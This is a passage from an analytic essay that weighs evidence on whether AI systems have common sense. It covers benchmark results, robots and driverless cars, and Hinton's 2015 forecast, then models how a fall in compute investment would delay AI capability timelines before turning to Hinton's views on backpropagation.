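The second column of scores averages 85.8%. It uses a very strict measure, the chance that a model gives sixteen right answers out of sixteen, four to each of the four questions in a family. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times out of six. It is right on 23 of 24 single tries, or 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question avoid the wrong one, so the model's score for the family is 33%.

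A low score can come from occasional slips like this one or from questions that a model always gets wrong. Averaged over all 18 models, each cause accounts for about half of the shortfall. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever slips. It got about eleven questions wrong almost every time and nearly all the others right every time.

People also make mistakes on these questions. On the original questions that survived the checks, 494 of 544 human answers (90.8%) were right, and the best five models all beat that on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people the same question several times or show them the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. If people's mistakes were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would give sixteen right answers in a row only 21% of the time. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, so the real figure could be much higher. Still,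 the 85.8% doesn't show that the best models are less consistent than people.

It does show that people and the models fail at different things. People did worst on arithmetic and logic and best on pictures, and the models did the reverse. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Letting a model reason for longer hardly helps with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 points on vision questions.

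*HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test made up only of visual questions that people can solve, found a wider gap. The best of eight models answered 65.6% of its 2,876 questions correctly at least once in three tries.

Most of the errors are like those of a person with poor eyesight, who may miscount the mugs and still know that hot coffee burns, so they reveal little about whether a model knows how the world works. Only 16 of the 544 questions are labeled "commonsense and physical reasoning". In 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, a change that an attentive person would notice. These errors look the most like a lack of common sense.

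Kelly and colleagues argue that the top models rarely lack the ability, because they got at least one right answer in practically every family. This is weak evidence, because a program guessing at random among five plausible answers would be right at least once in sixteen tries 97% of the time. The models' scores of 96–98% on a single try are much better evidence.

The strict score matters more, however, for judging whether a model can be left alone to use its common sense. An assistant that answers a thousand simple questions a day with 97.8% accuracy makes 22 mistakes. It will make fewer on ordinary questions, since Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models get wrong. But people can usually guess which questions another person will find hard, and guessing this for a model is much more difficult.

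### Intuitive physics in video

A test of prediction comes closer to the example of the chair flying into the audience. Psychologists test babies by showing them an impossible event and timing how long they stare at it. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta, 2025) adapts this method for machines, using realistic computer-generated videos of about ten seconds. In some of the videos, something physically impossible happens, such as an object vanishing, changing shape, jumping from one place to another or passing through something solid.

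The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos show possible outcomes, in which the ball hits a brick and changes direction, or meets no brick and carries straight on. The other two show impossible ones, in which the ball carries straight on despite a brick in its way, or swerves when there is no brick. A model that always prefers straight paths will therefore be right half the time, much like a program that always picks the nearest noun in a Winograd schema.

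Language models that accept video can answer the question directly. For a model that predicts video, such as V-JEPA 2, experimenters measure surprise, the difference between what the model predicted and what came next. The impossible video should produce more surprise than the matching possible one.

People judged 96.4% of the videos correctly. V-JEPA 2 got 57.5% and the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 55.6%, although Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from about a dozen runs. Half the answers would be right by luck, so these scores flatter the machines. If a model knows the answer for a fraction k of the videos and guesses the rest, then

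score = k + ½(1 − k)

which gives k = 2 × score − 1. On this reckoning V-JEPA 2 knew the answer for 15% of the videos, and people knew it for 93%.

The first V-JEPA scored 98.3% on an earlier version of the test, which had much simpler scenes. As with the Winograd schemas, the nearly perfect score turned out to depend on features of the test. The newer videos have moving cameras and hide objects for longer, and a model that can't remember a hidden object can't detect when something impossible has happened to it.

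More recent results are only a little better. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), researchers trained small programs to read the internal activity of video models and judge whether each event was possible. Accuracy ranged from roughly 55% to 68%, depending on the model and the kind of event. In November, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reported about 58% accuracy for V-JEPA 2. The same internal activity revealed which of four appearances a clip had with about 98% accuracy.

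LeCun can cite these results as evidence that machines don't yet understand the physical world. But they also count against his remedy, since V-JEPA 2 had already learned from a great deal of video. In the June experiment, models that generate video did about as well as models that predict encodings, although LeCun expects generation to be the worse way to learn. The results are weaker evidence about the newest language models, because those in the 2025 test were from GPT-4o's generation. Humanity's First Exam shows how quickly models have improved since. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, released about two months apart, had strict scores of 30.5% and 62.4% on questions about pictures.

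### Unfamiliar games

Lemire was already unconvinced in 2016 that Winograd schemas test common sense, because many people who can't read have it. His own test uses unfamiliar games from the App Store and almost no language.

A test very close to this one now exists. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from the App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. People tested and corrected them. Then 106 volunteers each played ten of the games for two minutes, and seven AI models played all of them. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused after each second of play while they chose their next moves.

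The best model scored 8.5% of what a typical person scored. This figure is a geometric mean, so a few very bad results lower it sharply. The minimum score is 1 and the median person's is 100, so a model that matched the median person on one game and failed completely on another would average √(100 × 1) = 10. The models' results were roughly this uneven. They made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games, made some progress on the rest, and beat the median person on a few easy ones. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

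These were models from 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and scores on a similar test have risen sharply since then. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the aim is and how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July 2026 and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

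The models don't get these scores by trying everything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who completed the level. It wrote compact notes on where things were and what each control did, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and planned its moves from them. This is a world model in LeCun's sense, and a language model built it while playing a game it had never seen. The games' worlds are very simple, though, and their rules never involve chance.

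The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The leaderboard's figure for GPT-6 matches the higher score. That score seems the fairer comparison with people, since they remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness.

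A more serious difference from Lemire's test is that the model receives each position as text, as OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains. This leaves out visual perception, the source of most of the errors in Humanity's First Exam. Models can play some games from the picture alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed that way. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra has also finished a 3D puzzle game. But both games are around twenty years old and have many guides online, whereas Lemire wanted new games and a few minutes of practice.

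Astra and its successors have thus met the hardest part of Lemire's proposal, working out an unfamiliar game from very little experience. They have not clearly met the whole proposal, which requires playing a varied set of new games from the screen. Lemire asked only for the level of a five-year-old at simple games, so running the GameStore games again with current models might well show whether they meet it.

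### Robots and driverless cars

To control a robot, a system has to see the scene, predict what its movements will do and make them. A language model's performance depends on how much of this it has to do itself. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly. They do better when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot, and can then complete real tasks such as navigating and handling objects. Without such a controller, even the leading models could not control a humanoid robot, though newer ones had made real gains.

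In a combined system of this kind, the language model selects the next action and another program keeps the robot upright. People also walk without thinking about their knees, so this division of labour is no reason to deny that a machine has common sense, but neither part has learned to do the whole job.

Specialised robots have improved faster than some experts expected. One designer of difficult tasks for robots told Scientific American that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require a sense of touch. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. Usually, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. This teaches a skill well, but a child who has learned to spread peanut butter doesn't need hundreds of lessons to spread jam. The robots' success is therefore better evidence that they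 have practised a task than that they have general knowledge about knives and bread.

Driverless cars have operated far more in the real world than any household robot. In Waymo's published safety studies, its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

But the cars have also made mistakes that few people would make. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across the road. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second one did too. No one was injured. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The company corrected the software and issued a recall.

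The two halves of this record are compatible because most crashes happen in familiar situations, where it helps never to be drunk, tired or distracted, while drivers need common sense for unfamiliar situations. For example, almost anyone who sees a pickup being towed will expect it to follow the tow truck, whichever way it faces, even if they have never practised for this. Lemire thought that nobody could drive a car without some common sense, and Levesque made the same assumption about resolving pronouns. Waymo's cars suggest that a machine needs less common sense than Lemire thought in order to drive more safely than people, at least in familiar situations.

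### Scoring the 2015 forecast

Hinton's decade ended in May 2025. Whether machines had common sense by then, or have it now, depends on the standard:

| Standard | May 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right, in language | Met | Met |
| Reliably right | Not met | Close for text, further off for pictures |
| Able to act in the physical world | Not met | Not met |

Average performance in language is the standard closest to what Hinton said, since he was talking about reasoning and conversation. Language models were solving Winograd schemas by 2019, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for commonsense knowledge. Hinton's supporters can reasonably say that he was right, and on time, but not that the models passed a test he had set, because he never said how good "common sense" had to be. Chace and Hanson didn't specify this either, and left their judge to decide.

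Levesque did set a standard in advance, and programs came close to meeting it six years before Hinton's deadline. The test's creators then decided that it had been the wrong test. People who believe in rapid progress often complain that sceptics change the standard once programs approach it. That complaint is only partly fair here, because Hofstadter had already made the creators' objection in 2011, when no program could do much better than guess.

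Sceptics who ask for reliability have a weaker claim to have set that standard in advance. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues wrote that there was little evidence that language models could do commonsense reasoning "consistently well", and Kelly and colleagues published their strict scores eighteen months after Hinton's decade had ended. The verdict of "not met" for May 2025 is also partly an inference. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had a strict score of only 51.7% on Humanity's First Exam, but it was one of the models Kelly and colleagues used to choose the questions, which lowers its score. A standard adopted after the results are known is poor evidence about whether a forecast came true, though it can still be the right one for a company deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised.

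LeCun and Brooks judge common sense by physical action. Brooks wrote down his forecasts about robots in 2018 and LeCun published his position paper in 2022, so both were on record before the decade was over. Hinton mentioned motor control in 2020, but as a separate ability that machines would also need. Robots' failures are therefore evidence against the claim that machines have common sense, broadly defined, but hardly any evidence against what Hinton said in 2015.

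Lemire's test is the only one of these that was proposed specifically for the bet's question, in advance and in terms others could check. If ARC-AGI-3 is a fair substitute for it, the timing was very close. Two weeks before the bet's deadline of 23 July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July, one day too late to help Chace, and GPT-6 nearly completed the test on 2 September.

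## How a fall in investment would change the dates

OpenAI's rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 came while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were spending about $2 billion a day on capital projects. If that spending fell sharply, progress would slow, and the slowdown would be larger the more closely ability follows compute. Whitfill and colleagues have calculated the slowdown for software work. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that efficiency improves faster when researchers have more compute for experiments.

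### How the time horizon follows compute

The derivation uses growth rates, written here as g. Suppose that 1% more effective compute, A × C, always makes the time horizon γ% longer. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)]

To find g(A), divide the second equation, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, by A:

g(A) ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

More compute for experiments, E, makes the algorithms improve faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The two effects balance when E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which means that λ × g(E) = β × g(A), or

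g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Whitfill and colleagues reckon that this balance returns within months of a disturbance, because compute is growing so quickly. If developers also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at a single rate, g, and

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The factor multiplying g is constant. With their estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, it is about 0.89, so the time horizon grows almost as fast as compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so that compute doubles in a year instead of quadrupling, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

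For example, a working month is about 167 hours. A model with a two-hour time horizon would need 6.4 doublings to reach a month, which is 83.5 times as long. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and at that pace 6.4 doublings would take 45 months. If compute growth halves at the start, the same doublings would take 89 months.

The paper's forecast has a more gradual slowdown. It follows OpenAI's 2025 projections of its spending, in which compute keeps growing at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under this forecast, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because a model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon and so has further to grow to reach a month when the slowdown begins.

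Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in compute. The theory predicts that plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales gives a straight line for each family, with the same slope. A single slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation in horizon within the families. The figure rose to 94.9% when the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have trained a model to the same loss. By this estimate, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

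The fit is good, but it is based on two families, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The lines also flattened a little at the top. If the flattening is real, each further increase in the horizon needs more compute than the last, so a slowdown causes a longer delay. In that version of the forecast, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late, compared with two years in the main version.

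### The example with METR's latest figures

METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

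METR's older tasks were too short for the newest models, and it warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now have a time horizon of about a working week, which doubles every 3.6 months.

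Going from 40 hours to 167 takes only 2.1 doublings. At the latest pace, these would take seven months, or fifteen if compute growth halves. The slowdown that caused a delay of almost four years in the first example causes one of about seven months here, because far fewer doublings remain.

The result depends a lot on whether METR's tasks resemble real work. OpenAI has measured its agents on research tasks from its own staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours for OpenAI's research, less than a tenth of METR's figure.

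| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to reach 167 hours | Months if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (first example) | 7 months | 45 | 89 |
| 40 hours (METR, November 2026) | 3.6 months | 7 | 15 |
| 3 hours (OpenAI's own research tasks) | 3.6 months | 21 | 42 |

The last row may still be too optimistic about the pace. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that OpenAI's horizon on its own work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. Some of that gap may come from impossible tasks, since employees don't check that a task can be done before they give it to an agent. Naam discusses this objection.

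Errors in the horizon matter less for the dates. METR's estimates have always had wide margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than twenty. For that model's successor, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The intervals are wide partly because few people have done the long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and most of the times in the new set are also estimates.

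In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that such errors could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts a date by a little over four months.

The new figures are a bigger problem for the theory. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the week-long horizon would have arrived around January 2028, but it came in 2026. If the horizon's growth rate has almost doubled, the growth rate of compute should have almost doubled too, from about three times a year to nine or ten. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's capacity grew about threefold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, and its compute budget is roughly tripling again in 2026. More efficient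 chips add some growth, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

Part of the jump could come from METR's change of tasks. One possible explanation for the rest is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards those that pass a check. It works especially well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Another possible explanation is that AI has started to do some of the research.

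### Whether compute or researchers set the pace

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute alone limits the search for better algorithms. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, a runaway process in which AIs that do research keep improving AI without needing more chips. They also tried a version that includes human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continues at that pace while compute growth halves, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%, and the 89 months in the first example become about 81. Adding people therefore makes little difference. Adding AIs that do research could make a much larger difference, because a company with enough chips can start ten thousand of them in an afternoon.

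The strongest evidence that they already do is METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on Whitfill's assumption.

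OpenAI is more cautious about its own speed-up. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than either because research has many other bottlenecks. The November figures fit this expectation, since agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

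Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion from METR. It saw no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the company's trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment, much as Whitfill and colleagues would. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

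The companies may differ, or they may be measuring different things. None of them can cleanly separate the effect of compute from the effect of AI researchers, because both have improved together. To do so, a laboratory would have to get better AI researchers while its compute stayed flat. No leading laboratory has tried that on purpose, but a fall in funding would in effect create those conditions.

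A fall in investment would still affect a laboratory that used AI systems as researchers, because they run on the same chips as its experiments. Some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to Udinmwen. With less money, a laboratory would have fewer agents and run fewer experiments. But it could keep what the agents had already discovered, and better algorithms would let it do more with its remaining chips. The doubling of delays in the Whitfill model is therefore probably too pessimistic for software research at a company like Anthropic, although the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

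### Why the time horizon is a poor guide to common sense

METR's time horizon ranks tasks by how long they take a person, and most common-sense judgments take almost no time. An adult who sees the chair leave the stage knows within a second that people will raise their arms. On METR's scale, this prediction would be among the easiest tasks, far shorter than any in its collection. Yet a model that can do programming work that takes a person a week can still miscount the mugs in a photograph.

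Even within software, the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

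METR also chose tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and easy for a computer to mark. These conditions remove most of the need for common sense, because the AI doesn't have to guess what a manager meant or notice that a request makes no sense. In earlier work, METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

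The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

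Designing an evaluation takes expertise as well as common sense, so these results don't measure common sense either. But they show that progress on checkable tasks can be well ahead of progress on other tasks. The delays in the Whitfill model are therefore best read as estimates for checkable computer work. The model indicates at most the direction of the effect for common sense, and it has no data on machines that handle objects.

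### Why spending cannot keep multiplying

Some forecasters who expect early dates also expect the chance of success to fall if those dates pass. They reason that developers have increased compute partly by spending several times as much every few years, which can't go on for long. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that nine large cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025. If that amount doubled every year, it would pass $15 trillion in 2030, about half of current annual US output. Well before then, growth in compute would have to come mainly from better chips and the growth in spending that the economy could support.

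Suppose nobody knows how much compute a target such as AGI requires, and each doubling of compute has a 5% chance of reaching it. While compute quadruples every year, it doubles twice a year, and the yearly chance of success is about 10%. If growth slows to 40% a year, compute doubles only about once every two years, and the yearly chance falls to about 2.5%. Four fast years would give a 34% chance of success, and the ten slow years after them would add only another 15 percentage points. On these assumptions, success is more likely to come this decade than in any later one, and if it has not come by 2030, the wait will probably be long.

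The conclusion depends on the assumption that compute is what's missing. If a target needs a conceptual breakthrough, the chance of reaching it depends on how many people are looking for one and how well they can test their ideas. Even with slower growth, researchers would have more compute each year than the year before. A good idea might also need far less compute than present methods, in which case the calculation would be based on the wrong quantity.

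For common sense in the physical world, the limit is also much further away. AMI Labs' first funding round was about a thousandth of what the largest companies will spend in 2026, and the published JEPA models are small. If video and robot models were the best use of chips, developers could give them a hundred times as much compute by moving it from other work, even if total compute hardly grew. The argument for a peak this decade therefore applies first to the largest language models, and perhaps much later to robots.

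### Spending, revenue and share prices in 2026

Forecasters disagree about when the slowdown will begin. Masoni (2026), in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, reports projections by the bank UBS that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will rise 76% in 2026, to $673 billion, then 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. That gives about $840 billion in 2027 and $890 billion in 2028. UBS's 2026 figure may be too low, since Chang puts that year's total for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta above $720 billion. In late October, Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, cited projections of nearly $800 billion for those four companies and Oracle in 2026, then $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Spending would therefore rise once more, in 2027, and then level off.

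TrendForce expects much faster growth. In October it raised its forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, which would take combined spending by the nine companies it tracks past $1.5 trillion. Four of the nine are Chinese, so the totals aren't comparable with UBS's. Spending can also grow faster than compute. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to more expensive equipment. If servers cost 20% more, a 60% rise in spending buys only 33% more of them.

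Share prices have already fallen sharply twice. By mid-July the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was nearly 18% below its June peak, though it had still more than doubled in a year. Masoni describes signs that lenders were becoming cautious too. In February investors offered to buy nearly five times as many bonds as were on sale, but by July this had fallen to less than twice as many. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns could suddenly cut off financing and turn the boom into a long bust.

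The second fall came in late October, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that it was spending more cash than it took in. Its shares lost about 12% in their worst day on record. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon still went ahead with their spending plans, and Microsoft said its spending would accelerate. Investors remained interested in AI, and in November they paid about $81 billion for shares in Anthropic, in what the Associated Press describes as the largest public offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

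The revenue needed to justify this investment is large but has become less predictable. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, equal to thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

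OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Together the two companies take in about $118 billion a year at these rates, around 15% of what the five large American companies are spending on capital projects. Those five also use their data centres for search, advertising and other customers, so the two developers don't have to cover all of this spending. But if OpenAI's revenue stayed flat for a few more months, it would be harder to borrow money for sites built mainly for its use.

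This report on OpenAI is the main financial news of early December. No forecaster appears to have revised its capital spending figures since.

### Falling share prices, slower growth and an actual cut

A fall in share prices leaves existing chips in service but makes it harder for companies to raise money. Meta announced plans in October to raise $95 billion by selling new shares. After a 12% fall in its share price, a company has to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount. Microsoft can pay for most of its building from its profits, but the smaller companies that rent out AI chips can't. Ma reports that their borrowing costs have risen sharply and that some may have to cut back. OpenAI gets part of its computing capacity from one of them, CoreWeave, so a fall in the markets could reduce the capacity available to its researchers within a few quarters, even if the largest companies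 kept building.

Slower growth in spending reduces compute growth only gradually, because last year's chips are still running and each year's chips are better. Suppose a dollar buys 30% more compute every year, all capital spending goes on compute, and no chips wear out. Using UBS's projections, a figure of $240 billion for 2024 and only equipment bought since then, the total develops like this:

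| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Compute per dollar (2024 = 1) | Total compute at year's end | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 240 | 1.00 | 240 | |
| 2025 | 382 | 1.30 | 737 | |
| 2026 | 673 | 1.69 | 1,875 | 2.5 times |
| 2027 | 841 | 2.20 | 3,723 | 2.0 times |
| 2028 | 892 | 2.86 | 6,270 | 1.7 times |

Under UBS's projection, spending grows by only 6% in 2028, but total compute still grows by about 70%. Measured in doublings per year, compute growth falls from 1.35 in 2026 to 0.75 in 2028, a drop of 44%. This slowdown is nearly the same as the halving in the earlier examples, but it takes two years and requires no cancellations.

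An actual cut in spending would be worse. If spending fell by half in 2027, to about $337 billion, and stayed there, total compute would still grow by 39% in 2027 and 37% in 2028. Measured in doublings, growth would be about 64% lower than in 2026. In the Whitfill model, going from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon would take about 21 months instead of seven.

These totals include the chips that serve customers, while the model covers only research compute. If investment fell, the two could grow at different rates. For example, a laboratory might use 60 units of compute for research and 40 for customers. If its total grew by 40%, to 140, while its customers' needs doubled to 80, research would still have 60. A company under pressure from investors would probably protect the compute that earns money, so research compute could stop growing while data centres were still opening.

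The lag depends on what the owners cancel. If they start no new sites from early 2027 and a site takes two years to build, the first missing buildings are those due in 2029. Developers then need some months to train and test a model, so the public would notice the gap in late 2029 or 2030. But servers make up most of the cost and are installed near the end, so an owner short of cash can leave a finished building half empty. In that case, the shortage begins within a year. Whitfill and colleagues leave such lags out of their model, though they acknowledge that some delay must exist.

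Most of the chips for the models of 2027 are already running or on order. A fall in investment that began next year would therefore have little effect on the AI Futures forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027, unless developers lost access to compute they rent. It would have a large effect on forecasts for the early 2030s, which depend on data centers that nobody has started building.

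A fall in investment would affect common sense in language differently from common sense about the physical world. Existing models would still answer everyday questions, and companies could keep making them more reliable on existing chips. Robots and world models need little compute so far, and a glut of unused chips might even make compute cheaper. But their development depends on funding for companies that have nothing to sell yet. AMI Labs' investors, for example, could decide not to fund another round long before any data centre closed.

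## Whether backpropagation has to be replaced

Extra compute brings machines closer to common sense only if their learning rule can use it to gain better knowledge of the world. Language models and LeCun's JEPA models both learn by backpropagation. If backpropagation can't produce common sense, when machines acquire it depends less on investment than on when somebody finds another rule. Hinton did as much as anyone to popularise backpropagation and later became its best-known doubter, but he has since changed his mind again.

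### Hinton's changing view

At a conference in Toronto in September 2017, Hinton told the news site Axios about backpropagation, "My view is throw it all away and start again." According to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), other scientists there still saw a central role for it, while Hinton thought real progress would probably require entirely new methods.

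Doubts about backpropagation were reasonable at the time, although researchers still had much to gain from it, and the large language models that followed all use it. That month MIT Technology Review described a program that mistook a picture of a girl brushing her teeth for one of a boy holding a baseball bat. The magazine added that a network might need 40 million pictures to recognise a hot dog, while a two-year-old needs to see one. It wondered whether researchers had already got nearly everything they could out of backpropagation.

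When Martin Ford later asked about the remark in *Architects of Intelligence*, Hinton said that the report had left out the context and that he had been talking about the brain. He said that if the brain doesn't use backpropagation, whatever it does use would be an interesting candidate for AI, but that to stop using backpropagation "would be crazy". This doesn't quite match the Axios report, in which he wanted new methods for AI as well, though that part was a paraphrase. Either way, the famous quotation is poor evidence that he expected backpropagation to fail.

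Hinton kept looking for the learning rule the brain uses. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (February 2022), he said he was beginning to think that the brain probably doesn't use backpropagation. The interviewer supposed that some young postdoc would find another learning algorithm, and Hinton joked that it might instead be "a very old researcher" hoping for one last stroke of luck. That December he presented his own algorithm, called forward-forward.

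Between the two, in GV's *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022), Hinton said that gradient descent had basically solved the problem of how a big network of neurons learns, and that deep learning had hit no roadblocks. There is no contradiction, because gradient descent needs some estimate of how each weight affects the error, and backpropagation is only one way to get it.

Hinton changed his view of backpropagation in the spring of 2023, while he was thinking about how to make computers use less energy. In a panel discussion that October, recorded by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), he said he had suddenly realised that digital systems trained by backpropagation might be a better form of intelligence than the brain. For fifty years he had thought that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he no longer really believed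 this. In the abstract for a November talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) wrote that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware".

Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that in May 2023 Hinton also thought models like GPT-4, which are trained with backpropagation, were starting to do commonsense reasoning. He was impressed that they knew about a thousand times as much as a person despite having far fewer connections. This is evidence that backpropagation can store a lot of knowledge in a network, but it doesn't show how much a network can learn from a single experience.

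### Why researchers look for a replacement

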